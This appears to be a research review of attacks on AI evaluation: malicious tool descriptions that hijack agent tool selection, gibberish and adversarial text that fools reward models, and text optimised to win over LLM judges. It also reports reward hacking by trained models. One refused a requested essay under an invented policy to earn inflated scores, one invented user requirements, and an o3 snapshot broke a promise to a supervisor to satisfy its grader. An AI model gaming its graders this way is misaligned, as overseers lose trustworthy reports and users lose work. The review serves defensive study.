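Dai, Sun and Tao (2026), in *Spoofing the Toolbox*, studied an attacker who never sees the target agent's choices. Their attack, TSA, uses a surrogate, an openly available model that stands in for the target, and observes only which tool the surrogate picks. It sorts each choice into four outcomes: the malicious tool, the legitimate tool it imitates, some other tool, or none. This gives the attacker up to two bits of information per choice, compared with at most one from learning only whether the surrogate picked the malicious tool.

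The extra outcomes help when nothing has won, because they distinguish different ways of losing. If the surrogate picks no tool, the description has probably strayed from the task, and TSA makes it more like texts that worked. If the surrogate picks an unrelated tool, TSA combines the description with an earlier successful one. TSA makes larger changes until a description wins, then smaller ones. It starts with rewordings of the honest tool's description, which are already near the goal. Most of these initially include a blunt appeal to choose the tool, which the search can later remove.

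Dai and colleagues compared TSA with four earlier attacks. Two of these, a fixed attention-seeking tag and a set of advertising-style rewrites called GAPMA, use no answers from a model. The other two learn from which tool a model chooses. *Attractive Metadata Attack* (2025) describes an iterative search, AMA, which according to Dai and colleagues considers only whether the agent picked the attacker's tool. ToolHijacker, from *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (2025), grows a tree of descriptions and tests them on a surrogate model. The table gives success rates on two sets of tasks with ten tools available, first on Llama-3.3-70B, the surrogate used in TSA's search, and then on GPT-5, which the search never queried.

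| Attack | Answers used in the search | Llama-3.3-70B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tag | none | 48.2%, 44.6% | 42.6%, 76.6% |
| GAPMA | none | 43.3%, 45.4% | 36.2%, 51.1% |
| AMA | whether its tool won | 73.1%, 53.9% | 67.4%, 63.8% |
| ToolHijacker | a surrogate's choices | 75.2%, 83.0% | 80.9%, 88.7% |
| TSA | four outcomes on a surrogate | 88.7%, 87.9% | 92.1%, 90.1% |

In most trials the malicious tool had one real competitor, the tool it imitated, so a copy that the agent couldn't tell apart from the original would win about half the time. GAPMA's rewrites added almost nothing to that baseline. In a harder test, where three honest tools could do the job, an indistinguishable copy would win about a quarter of the time. TSA far exceeded that, winning 75.9%. Doubling the list from ten tools to twenty lowered TSA's success on Llama only to 80.1% on both sets of tasks.

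On Llama, all three attacks that learned from choices beat the two that didn't, which is good evidence that choices alone can guide a search. It is less certain that feedback with four outcomes works better than a simple win or loss. Dai and colleagues credit the richer feedback for TSA's lead over AMA, but the two attacks also rewrite descriptions differently. AMA's own paper reports success rates of 81% to 95% on four agents, well above its rates in this comparison, so test conditions matter too.

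A signal also helps little if the search can't make use of it. A basic version of TSA, which gave the rewriting model only the outcome and how natural the text sounded, succeeded 40% of the time, no better than the fixed tag. Most of the improvement came from giving that model earlier winners and losers side by side, reusing past successes and adjusting the size of the changes.

The GPT-5 column shows that hiding an agent's choices gives a provider only limited protection. TSA took about four and a half minutes of computing per task on openly available models, and the resulting descriptions worked on GPT-5 even though the search never queried it. Transfer isn't guaranteed, since ToolHijacker fell from 75.2% on Llama to 42.6% on a Qwen coding model. But an attacker who can search on other models faces no query limit set by the target and no risk that the target's owner will notice.

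## Probing reward models through their scores and preferences

A reward model gives every response a numerical score, while shopping assistants and tool-using agents usually reveal only a ranking or a winner. Several of the top-ranked reward models are free to download, so an attacker can query them without limit. To build a reward model, developers show people two responses to the same prompt, record which one they prefer, and train a language model to output scores that agree with those preferences.

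The Bradley-Terry formula links the scores to the preferences. If responses $a$ and $b$ have scores $r_a$ and $r_b$, the predicted chance that a person prefers $a$ is

$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \sigma(r_a - r_b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_a-r_b)}}.$$

If two responses have equal scores, the predicted chance that people prefer the first is 50%. It rises to 73% if the first leads by 1 and 95% if it leads by 3. Training adjusts the model to make the recorded preferences as likely as possible. The penalty for each pair is $-\ln\sigma(r_w - r_l)$, where $r_w$ is the score of the response people preferred and $r_l$ is the score of the one they rejected. The penalty is 0.31 if the preferred response leads by 1 and 1.31 if it trails by 1.

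The formula uses only the gap between two scores. Adding 100 to every score would leave every prediction unchanged, so the scores have no natural zero. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore shifted their reward models to a common zero before comparing them. They also had to correct the size of the gaps, because their training labels always favoured the better response and carried no information about how much better it was.

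### Recovering score gaps from choices

Suppose a system hides its scores but picks between two responses at random, with the probabilities the formula gives. An attacker can submit the same pair many times, measure how often $a$ wins, and run the formula backwards:

$$r_a - r_b = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

A win rate of 73% implies a score gap of 1.0. With $n$ repeated comparisons, the standard error of the estimated gap is about $1/\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}$, which is 0.23 after 100 comparisons and 0.07 after 1,000. An interface that shows only winners can therefore reveal the hidden score gap quite precisely.

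Large gaps are harder to measure because the weaker response almost never wins. At a gap of 5 it wins about seven times in 1,000, and the standard error after 1,000 comparisons is 0.39. At a gap of 16 it wins about once in nine million. But an attacker who has texts with scores in between can measure the small gaps and add them up. Sixteen steps of 1.0, each compared 1,000 times, would give the total with a standard error of about 0.29, using 16,000 queries.

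An attacker can infer the gaps between scores from a system's choices only if those choices vary at random, since a deterministic chooser reveals only the order. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved more generally that, with unlimited data, choices that follow the Bradley-Terry model reveal the sizes of rewards, while in some settings noiseless choices reveal only their order. They warn that the result relies heavily on the exact form of the randomness. An attacker who doesn't know how random the system is can recover the gaps only up to a common factor, because if the system doubled every score before choosing, every gap the attacker infers would double too.

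### Gibberish that outscores GPT-5

TOMPA, an attack described in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026), needed no such reconstruction because it had access to the reward model's scores. It finds meaningless text that scores very highly. Its main target was an open Skywork reward model based on Llama, which ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models.

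In TOMPA, an attacking language model writes a response to a prompt, and a program replaces every word fragment with another according to a fixed scheme, like a substitution cipher. The reward model scores the resulting gibberish as an answer to the prompt. Reinforcement learning then trains the attacking model to write responses whose scrambled versions score well. The scrambling lets a model that normally writes fluent prose search through text that no fluent writer would produce.

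Zhang, Huo and colleagues tried two schemes. One read the attacking model's token IDs as if they came from the target's vocabulary, which was different, and the other shuffled a vocabulary that both models shared. They trained on 10,000 prompts from real conversations, with eight responses to each, so a single pass used 80,000 scores. The attack never used the reward model's weights or gradients, but both schemes required knowing its vocabulary.

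They then tested the attack on 100 other prompts, again with eight responses each, and counted a success whenever the gibberish outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. They repeated the experiment on a Skywork reward model based on Qwen.

| Response | Mean score, Llama-based | Beats GPT-5 | Mean score, Qwen-based | Beats GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | +17.48 | – | +8.12 | – |
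| Random fragments | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1.0% |
| TOMPA, mismatched vocabularies | +33.64 | 97.6% | +16.86 | 97.9% |
| TOMPA, shuffled vocabulary | +43.78 | 100% | +14.81 | 92.9% |

Taken literally, the 16-point gap between +33.64 and +17.48 would mean that only about one person in ten million prefers GPT-5's answer to the gibberish. The trained attacker could also write responses to new prompts without any further scores, whereas hill climbing on a product description has to start again for every product.

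The random strings rule out the simple explanation that the reward model overrates anything unlike its training data. They are about as unfamiliar as text can be, yet none of them beat GPT-5 on the Llama-based model. Shuffling the vocabulary wasn't enough on its own either. Before training, responses written with the shuffled vocabulary averaged −18.15, well below the random strings, and only nine of 800 beat GPT-5.

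Luck is an unlikely explanation, although this baseline is a weaker test of it because it used only eight random strings per prompt. The best of the eight averaged −2.33, only about one point above the mean. If random strings' scores follow a bell curve, even the best of 80,000 would reach only about 0, more than 17 points below GPT-5's average. The attack must have learned from the reward model's scores which patterns it overvalues.

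Those patterns worked only at full length. When Zhang, Huo and colleagues cut the mismatched-vocabulary responses short, every version of up to 1,792 fragments scored lower on average than GPT-5's answers. Extending the text from 1,792 to 2,048 fragments raised the average score from about +7 to more than +30. An attacker building such a text piece by piece would have seen little sign of success for the first seven-eighths of its length. A limit of 1,792 fragments would have stopped most of these particular responses, but an attacker could train again under the limit.

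### Would ranks have been enough?

TOMPA received exact scores, but its training rule discards part of the information in them. The rule comes from group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method for training language models, which compares each response only with the others written for the same prompt. For a group with scores $R_1, \dots, R_G$, response $i$ gets the weight

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

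A positive weight makes similar responses more likely in future, and a negative weight makes them less likely.

Suppose the operator tries to disguise the scores by publishing $aR + b$, with $a$ positive. The mean becomes $a$ times the old mean plus $b$, and the standard deviation becomes $a$ times the old one. Both $a$ and $b$ then cancel, leaving every weight as it was. In this example with four responses, the operator divides each score by ten and adds 50:

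| Response | True score | Published score | GRPO weight from either | Weight from rank alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 52.0 | +1.60 | +2.00 |
| B | 14 | 51.4 | 0.00 | +0.67 |
| C | 12 | 51.2 | −0.53 | −0.67 |
| D | 10 | 51.0 | −1.07 | −2.00 |

Using a different $a$ and $b$ for every prompt wouldn't help, because the rule never compares scores across prompts. Rounding and added noise are not rescalings of this kind, so the argument doesn't cover them.

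*GRRM* (2026), a paper on training translation models, notes that GRPO reinforces a response only if its score beats its group's average, and that a reward model that puts two responses in the wrong order pushes training the wrong way. The spacing of the scores also matters. In the example, Response B ranks second but gets no weight because its score equals the average.

The last column of the table uses only the ranking of the responses, not the gaps between their scores. The best response gets +2, the worst gets −2, and the rest fall at equal intervals between them. *GOPO* (Choi, Saha and colleagues, 2026) proposed this rule for ordinary training. Zhang, Huo and colleagues didn't try TOMPA with ranks alone, so the GOPO experiments are the closest test of that approach.

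Choi and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen model to summarise text, chat and follow instructions, with eight responses per prompt. In most runs, a Qwen-based Skywork reward model, like TOMPA's second target, scored the responses. Training on ranks reached GRPO's best score on held-out prompts in about half as many steps. As judge, GPT-5 preferred the largest rank-trained model's summaries in 52% to 61% of comparisons, depending on the stage of training and the randomness of the output. The advantage was smaller on chat, and GRPO won at some stages.

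Part of the extra speed probably comes from larger steps. With eight responses, the average squared weight is 1.71 under the rank rule and 1 under GRPO, and Choi and colleagues observed that rank-trained models moved away from their starting point faster. A GRPO run with a higher learning rate might have closed some of the gap. Even so, training on the order of the scores without their sizes did no visible harm.

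TOMPA would therefore probably work with ranks too. Eight gibberish responses can nearly always be ranked, even when all of them score far below a sensible answer, so the search would have a signal from the first round. However, ordinary training starts from sensible text, and nobody has shown that its results carry over to a search that starts at a score of −18. An attack that received only the best of the eight would get at most 3 bits per group, instead of up to 15.3 from the full ranking.

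### Using a second reward model to find bad responses

A high score doesn't prove that an attack has worked, because the response may be good. TOMPA avoids this problem by scrambling everything it submits. Adv-RM, the attack in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025), searches for responses without scrambling them and uses disagreement between two reward models to tell bad responses from good ones.

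Let $R_1$ be the target's score and $R_2$ the score from a second reward model. Adv-RM trains an attacking language model to maximise

$$R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y)$$

for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, provided that $R_1$ stays above the average for ordinary responses to that prompt. The constant $\lambda$ is usually greater than 1, so the attack gains most from responses that the second model rates very low. If a response misses the threshold, the attack gets a heavy penalty that shrinks as $R_1$ rises, which gives the search a direction even before it succeeds.

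In a laboratory test that used a large reward model in place of human judgement, the full method succeeded 93% of the time under a strict definition of success. Giving the two reward models equal weight cut the success rate to 16%, and removing the threshold cut it to zero.

Bukharin and colleagues also attacked three leading reward models. They counted these attacks as successful if the reward model scored the adversarial response above an ordinary one but a judge preferred the ordinary one.

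| Target | Human judges | DeepSeek-R1 as judge | Llama 405B as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Nemotron, 70 billion | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron, 340 billion | 79% | 76% | 82% |

The standard errors imply that people judged only about 50 examples for each of the two Nemotron models, but the differences from simpler attacks are far larger than the uncertainty. According to the human judges, replacing words with synonyms or training a model on the target's scores for too long succeeded only 13% to 24% of the time. Llama 405B's low figure for the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model may mean that the adversarial responses fooled Llama as well, a possibility Bukharin and colleagues raise.

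Unlike TOMPA, Adv-RM requires a second reward model whose mistakes differ from the target's, and it misses any bad response that both models overrate. It also subtracts one model's score from the other's, so the attack would have to be redesigned if the target returned ranks instead of scores. Rescaling the scores would again be a poor defence, since Bukharin and colleagues put all their reward models' scores on a common scale before subtracting.

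The attacks transferred poorly between reward models. Those involving the Skywork model sometimes transferred weakly, and those on one Nemotron model didn't work on the other. Fake tool descriptions, by contrast, worked on GPT-5 even though the search never queried it. Keeping a reward model private may therefore protect it better than hiding an agent's choices protects the agent, but three reward models and one attack are weak evidence for this.

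Bukharin and colleagues built Adv-RM mainly to defend reward models. They added about 1,000 pairs to the training data, each marking an ordinary response as better than an adversarial one, and trained a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds, their attack no longer worked. Language models trained on the new scores kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps as with the old ones. The process takes about three times as much compute as standard training, and adding more adversarial pairs made the results worse, perhaps because the pairs were too similar. A reward model that resists Adv-RM may not resist TOMPA's gibberish, and Zhang, Huo and colleagues leave training on such gibberish to future work.

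Distrusting any response on which two reward models disagree would be a less demanding defence, but in the laboratory test disagreement was informative only when it was large. Its correlation with true quality was −0.70 on adversarial responses and −0.05 on ordinary ones, so penalising disagreement throughout training would mostly add noise.

### Over-optimisation in ordinary training

Searching for high scores can produce worse responses even when nobody intends an attack. Gao and colleagues measured this in 2022, using a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on the gold model's labels for pairs of responses, then optimised responses against the smaller models and scored the results with the gold model. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and later fell, a pattern known as over-optimisation.

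When the system picks the best of $n$ responses, Gao and colleagues found that the gold score follows

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}}.$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the smaller reward model, and the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. The expression under the root measures how far the selected responses have moved from the model's usual output. In other units, it is also the most a customer can learn from seeing only the winning draft. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, and its predictions were correct up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning they found a similar curve, with $\log d$ replacing the $d$ inside the brackets. Larger reward models and more training data both delayed the decline, but they found no simple rule for the effect of data.

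Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supplied one. Let $M$ be the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and $K$ the distance, measured as above but without the square root, that the optimised model may move from its starting point. They proved that, in a simplified model of the problem, the largest achievable gain in true quality grows roughly as

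$$\sqrt{\min\{\ln M,\; K\}}.$$

Once $K$ exceeds about $\ln M$, further optimisation can still raise the score but can add little real quality. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the limit on real quality by only about 41%.

In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the best achievable gain closely followed the predicted curve. For the smallest reward model, a curve in $\ln M$ fitted almost as well as one in $\sqrt{\ln M}$, but for the two larger models the square-root curve fitted better when labels were error-free. The law has the same form whether the labels always identify the better response or vary according to the Bradley-Terry model, which changed about a third of them in the experiments. Bradley-Terry labels contain information about score gaps that error-free labels lack, but the search for good responses didn't depend on it.

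Over-optimisation can also occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found it in methods that train a language model directly on preferences, and Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning curve fitted those results well. Neither line of work predicted how far a deliberate search could go. When Bukharin and colleagues over-optimised a model for three times the optimal duration, it often still wrote good responses with minor quirks, such as too much formatting.

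In ordinary training, the language model itself searches for high scores, and one strategy that can earn them is to work out what the grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for this strategy in snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. They trained copies of an early and a late snapshot on invented documents. In one set, the automatic grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and in the other set the two preferences were reversed. The copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The late snapshot broke the promise 87% of the time when trained on documents in which the grader rewarded completion, and 9% of the time when the grader rewarded honesty. The early snapshot did so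 40% and 24% of the time, so the effect of the grader's supposed preference grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The trend comes from a single training run and mostly short coding tasks, and Højmark and colleagues can't exclude side effects of the invented documents. Models trained against LLM judges have the same incentive to work out what the grader rewards. Hiding the scores from outsiders would not remove that incentive, because training feeds the scores back to the model.

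## Optimising text against a language-model judge

An LLM judge receives the response in the same prompt as its own instructions, so it can mistake part of the response for an instruction, the end of the response or a verdict on it. An attacker can therefore look for text that causes these mistakes, as well as text that looks good.

### A constant answer that won benchmarks

The best-known demonstration is *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang et al., 2024), which entered "null models" in three benchmarks. A null model gives the same answer to every question, so people would never prefer its answer to a real reply. One of the benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2.0, uses a GPT-4 model to compare the entrant's answers to 805 instructions with those of a reference model. Its main result is a length-controlled win rate, which corrects for the judge's preference for long answers. The best null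 model reached 86.5%, though the judges used in the paper are now several generations old.

The researchers designed most of the winning text by hand. They first had ChatGPT write persuasive answers that praised themselves, but these won less than 1% of the time. They next wrote a response laid out like the judge's own form, which disrupted the judge's comparison of the texts. That response won 76.8% of the time without any search. Finally, a program made random changes to a string placed before this response and kept the version that worked best on ten instructions from a public collection, without using the benchmark's own instructions.

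| Benchmark and judge | Designed by hand | After the search | Best verified real model, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled, GPT-4 | 76.8% | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, raw win rate, GPT-4 | 59.5% | 76.9% | 51.3% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto, GPT-4 | 67.2% | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench, score out of 10, GPT-4 | 7.75 | 9.55 | 8.96 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled, Llama-3-8B | 2.9% | 95.4% | – |
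| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled, Llama-3-70B | 0.4% | 95.1% | – |

The search added about ten percentage points to the headline figure with GPT-4 as the judge, but it failed on GPT-4 without the handmade text. With the Llama judges, it accounted for nearly the whole result. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the Llama models followed instructions less well and so were less easily misled by the handmade text. The Llama searches were also much longer, at 8,192 steps compared with 384 for GPT-4. If each step tried one change and tested it in both orders, the GPT-4 search took about 7,700 judgements and each Llama search about 131,000.

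The length correction helped the attack because the null answers were short. Their length-controlled win rates were higher than their raw ones, by 17 points before the search and 10 points after it. Keeping the judge's exact instructions secret offered little protection. When the researchers searched against paraphrased instructions on Llama-3-8B and then tested the result on the real ones, the win rate was still 92.1%.

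AlpacaEval's judge compares two answers, but the search probably used more information than which answer won. Zheng and colleagues measured progress by the log-probability that the judge would pick the null model. Their result therefore doesn't show how far an attacker could get by learning only the winner of each comparison.

### Training a model against a judge that reasons

Newer judges write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, which might make them harder to fool. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* by training language models against such judges. Like Gao and colleagues in their work on reward models, they used a strong model instead of people as the gold standard, in this case gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model whose reasoning is visible. It scored about 164,000 responses from 0 to 9, and they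 trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores.

Some of these smaller judges learned to output a score immediately. Others first learned to imitate the gold-standard judge's written reasoning, and were then rewarded for accurate scores through reinforcement learning. Both kinds came to agree closely with the gold-standard judge. On a scale where 100 means perfect agreement, a non-reasoning judge with 14 billion parameters reached 87.8 and a reasoning judge with 4 billion reached 85.9. These scores gave developers little reason to expect the two judges to produce different results in training.

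Liu and colleagues then trained three small language models against each judge for up to 1,200 steps, which took more than a million scores per run. The reward was the average of the ten possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one, so it could register much smaller improvements than the whole number a judge would normally print.

Training against non-reasoning judges led to the usual over-optimisation. The judge used in training eventually gave most models almost the maximum score, while the gold-standard judge's score rose and then collapsed. Larger judges delayed the collapse, but neither they nor a penalty for moving away from the original model prevented it.

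The gold-standard score of models trained against the reasoning judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. The higher scores did not reflect better responses. When asked for a 350-word essay on habits that lead to success, the trained Llama-3.1-8B model refused, cited an invented policy against writing such essays, and added an assessment that praised the refusal. The researchers read 100 of its responses and found the same strategy throughout.

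The judges already had instructions to give very low marks to text written to trick them. Even after Liu and colleagues rewrote the instructions to target this particular strategy, the gold-standard judge failed to detect it.

This result exposes a weakness in experiments that use a stronger model as the measure of true quality. If the optimised text gets inflated scores from both the training judge and the stronger model, the two scores don't diverge and the over-optimisation goes unnoticed.

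### Did the deception carry over?

The deceptive Llama model also did well on Arena-Hard-V2, which uses different questions and a different judge, GPT-4.1, to compare each answer with one from a baseline model. Liu and colleagues entered two versions of Llama, one trained against a 4-billion-parameter judge that gave scores and the other against an 8-billion-parameter judge that compared pairs. The table gives win rates with the benchmark's adjustment for style.

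| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained against comparisons | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained against scores | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.6% | 60.6% |

Without the style adjustment, the version trained against comparisons came first in both categories, with 99.2% and 97.2%. It had learned to claim that the user had set extra requirements, which its answer met and the rival answer didn't. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as real requirements. The trick works by making the other answer look worse, so training against a judge that sees one answer at a time would do little to reward it. That may be why only this version did well on the hard prompts.

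The training signal for that version came entirely from the judge's comparisons. For each prompt, the model wrote eight responses, the judge compared them in pairs, and each response's reward was the share of the other seven that it beat. This took about six times as long as training on scores, because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of responses. The gibberish attack on reward models left open whether a search could find deceptive text from the order of responses alone. This search did, although it started from fluent answers rather than gibberish.

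The table doesn't prove that comparing judges are easier to exploit than scoring judges. The comparing judge was twice the size of the scoring judge, and Arena-Hard-V2 also uses comparisons, so the version trained with comparisons was tested in the same format. Because pairwise experiments are costly, the researchers also ran too few to show how much results vary between runs.

The deception also worked on two judges that never scored a response during training, gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1. The training judge had learned to imitate scores and reasoning from gpt-oss-120b, but GPT-4.1 had no part in the training, so its failure is stronger evidence that the weakness is general. However, both judges are OpenAI models from 2025, and the models trained from Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B didn't reach the same level on Arena-Hard-V2, which Liu and colleagues attribute to differences between the starting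 models.

Further experiments suggest why the strategy also fooled the gold-standard judge. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge by reinforcement learning alone, without showing it the gold-standard judge's reasoning. It agreed with the gold-standard scores almost as well as the earlier judge had (85.1 against 85.9), but models trained against it fooled only the judge used in training. Giving a non-reasoning judge detailed marking criteria written by gpt-oss-120b raised its agreement to 89.7, but models trained against it didn't fool gpt-oss-120b either. Judges that had learned from short reasoning traces, averaging 43 tokens, led to worse over-optimisation than those that had learned from traces averaging 200, and both did worse than judges whose traces averaged 982.

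A plausible explanation is that a judge that imitates another's reasoning also acquires its blind spots. An attacker could then train an imitation on a judge's published reasoning and test attacks on the copy without limit, much as attackers targeting tool selection practised on open models. Liu and colleagues weren't trying to build such an attack, and one based on their experiment would have needed a very large number of reasoning traces. But the experiment suggests that a judge's reasoning reveals more of its weaknesses than its scores do.

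### Judges that compare and judges that score

Two studies seem to contradict each other about which kind of judge is easier to manipulate. Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024), in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, found that scores were much easier to manipulate than comparisons. They looked for a phrase of up to four words that would improve the verdict on any text it followed. They built the phrase one word at a time, trying every word in an English word list and keeping the one that helped most on a small set of texts. The judge was FlanT5-xl, a model with only 3 billion parameters.

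The main tests used 100 news articles, each with 16 machine-written summaries. Four added words raised the average score for overall quality from 3.73 to 4.74 out of 5. When the judge compared summaries instead, the best four words the search found raised the average win probability only from 50.0% to 51.3%. Raina and colleagues warn that these two scales aren't comparable, so they also report where the altered summary ranked among the 16. Its average rank improved from 8.50 to 1.03 under scoring and from 8.50 to 7.96 under comparison.

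Part of this difference may come from a weak search. Under comparison, the average rank was 7.48 with one added word. It worsened to 9.75 with two, which is worse than with no attack, then improved to 6.97 with three and worsened to 7.96 with four. A search that kept only real improvements would have stopped earlier and done better. Even the best of these ranks is far from the near-certain first place the attack achieved under scoring.

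The researchers also tested one explanation for the difference. The judge had compared each pair in both orders, so a phrase had to help its text from either position. They repeated the search with the altered text always first and then always second, but comparisons remained about as hard to manipulate, which leaves the reason unclear.

Attacks that raised scores didn't always transfer to larger judges. The four words found on FlanT5 raised the average summary score from 3.74 to 4.44 on Llama-2-7B but lowered it from 3.76 to 3.52 on GPT-3.5. Phrases found for attacking dialogue scores transferred better.

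Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, reached the opposite conclusion by changing the style of answers. They took answers by six older models to the 80 questions in MT-Bench and recorded which answer in each pair a judge preferred. They then had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering, with instructions to keep its factual claims unchanged, even false ones. They counted the preference as flipped if the judge now preferred the rewritten answer.

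| Judge | Flips when comparing | Flips when scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.8% | 9.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 37.8% | 8.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38.0% | 10.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 32.3% | 8.9% |

The three kinds of rewriting had almost the same effect on average. Some of the flipped verdicts may not be errors, because a clearer or more confident answer can be more useful to a reader. Others may come from rewriting itself, since Tripathi and colleagues compared each result with the verdict on the original answer, not with the verdict on a neutral rewrite.

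A second experiment avoids the first of these problems. The researchers wrote pairs of answers that followed a set of formatting instructions equally well and told the judges to consider nothing else. When scoring the answers, the judges gave both the same mark in 85% to 93% of cases. When comparing them, the judges could declare a tie but did so in only 2% to 7% of cases. When one answer broke one or two of the instructions but sounded more assertive, the two larger judges became much worse at picking the better answer in comparisons, while their scores remained about as accurate as before.

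The two studies differ sharply when put on a similar measure. An average summary in the first study starts with 7.5 of its 15 rivals ranked above it. Moving from rank 8.50 to 7.96 means overtaking 0.54 of them, or 7%. The same calculation for other tests gives the first three rows below, and the last row is the flip rate from the second study.

| Test | Attack | Comparing judge | Scoring judge |
|---|---|---|---|
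| Raina and colleagues, overall quality of summaries | searched phrase | 7% | over 99% |
| Raina and colleagues, factual consistency of summaries | searched phrase | 29% | 91% |
| Raina and colleagues, overall quality of dialogue | searched phrase | 14% | 97% |
| Tripathi and colleagues, chat answers | change of style | 35% | 9% |

These measures are similar but not identical. A flip concerns a single pair of texts, whereas the ranks being compared depend on each text's average result against all its rivals, and averaging smooths out individual reversals.

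The type of attack probably explains most of the conflict. A phrase that pushes a judge towards its top mark can work on almost any text when the judge sees that text alone. In a comparison, the judge can measure the text against a rival, and the phrase has to work whatever the rival is. A change of style is more effective in a comparison. If two answers are about equally good, a scoring judge can give both a 6, but a judge that has to name a winner may choose on tone if it finds no other difference.

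The judges also differed, as FlanT5 is older and smaller than most of those in the second study. However, size alone is an unlikely explanation, because the 3-billion-parameter judges in the second study flipped about as often as those with 70 billion or more.

An attacker who can add strange phrases would probably do better against judges that give scores, while one who has to submit natural prose would do better against judges that make comparisons. The training experiments on Arena-Hard-V2 suggest that a longer search may overcome the resistance of these comparison judges.

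Neither study measured how much an attacker learns from each kind of judge output. Raina and colleagues gave their search the judge's probabilities under both methods, so even the judge that compared texts gave a finely graded number as well as a winner. Tripathi and colleagues used a judge's first verdict on each MT-Bench pair only to choose which answer to rewrite, and didn't use the judge's verdict on the rewrite to revise it further. Both studies therefore concern how easily a verdict can be changed, rather than how quickly an attacker can learn to do so. Measuring what each kind of output reveals would require running the same search on the same judge with the same number of queries, and changing only the kind of output.

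### Different kinds of score for images

Scores from judges that rate pictures differ in how easily an attacker can change them. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2026) attacked models that assess how well an image matches a description. They changed the colour values in 750 generated images by at most 8 on a 255-step scale. Their strongest attack used the model's gradients, so it shows what an attacker with full access could do, not what one could do with only the judge's answers.

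The judges calculated scores in three ways. One used the probability that the model would answer "yes" when asked whether the image matched the description. Another broke the description into many small questions and combined the answers. The last had the model write a rating. The table gives one example of each, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Kind of score | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
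| Probability of "yes" | 63.0 → 98.6 | 75.4 → 89.0 |
| Many small questions | 87.4 → 98.1 | 82.4 → 96.6 |
| Written rating | 89.2 → 89.9 | 82.0 → 93.2 |

On LLaVA, the written rating hardly moved while the probability of "yes" rose almost to the maximum. This resembles the failed attempt to guide an attack by Qwen's stated confidence, which often stayed the same when the underlying numbers changed. But the probability also had more room to rise, and the attack directly optimised the image to make "yes" more likely.

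On Qwen, written ratings gave no such protection. The attack closed 62% of the gap between the original rating and 100, compared with 55% for the probability of "yes". Two other kinds of written rating moved by similar amounts. Hiding a judge's probabilities may therefore remove information that guides a search without making the judge's written verdict hard to change.

All six methods in these image-quality tests gave scores, and none compared two images. The results therefore can't settle whether comparing judges are safer.

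### When the search finds the judge's mistakes

A search that stops when a judge reports success can also stop because the judge made an error. This is a particular problem in jailbreak research, where a judge often decides whether a reply is harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked such decisions against 6,642 human labels. The replies came from four open models, which were given 100 harmful requests either directly or through one of four attacks.

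One of these, Best-of-N, sends up to 10,000 randomly altered copies of the same request and looks for a reply that the judge calls harmful. Suppose the target never gives a harmful reply, and the judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in a thousand. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success grows quickly with the number of tries:

$$P(\text{false success}) = 1-(1-0.001)^n.$$

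| Tries | Chance that the judge reports a success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 200 | 18% |
| 2,000 | 86% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% |

A judge that is right 99.9% of the time on harmless replies is accurate enough to evaluate a single attempt. But if an attack makes 10,000 attempts per request and all the replies are harmless, the judge would wrongly mark about ten of them as successes on average. The attack would therefore appear to succeed on almost every request even if it never broke the model.

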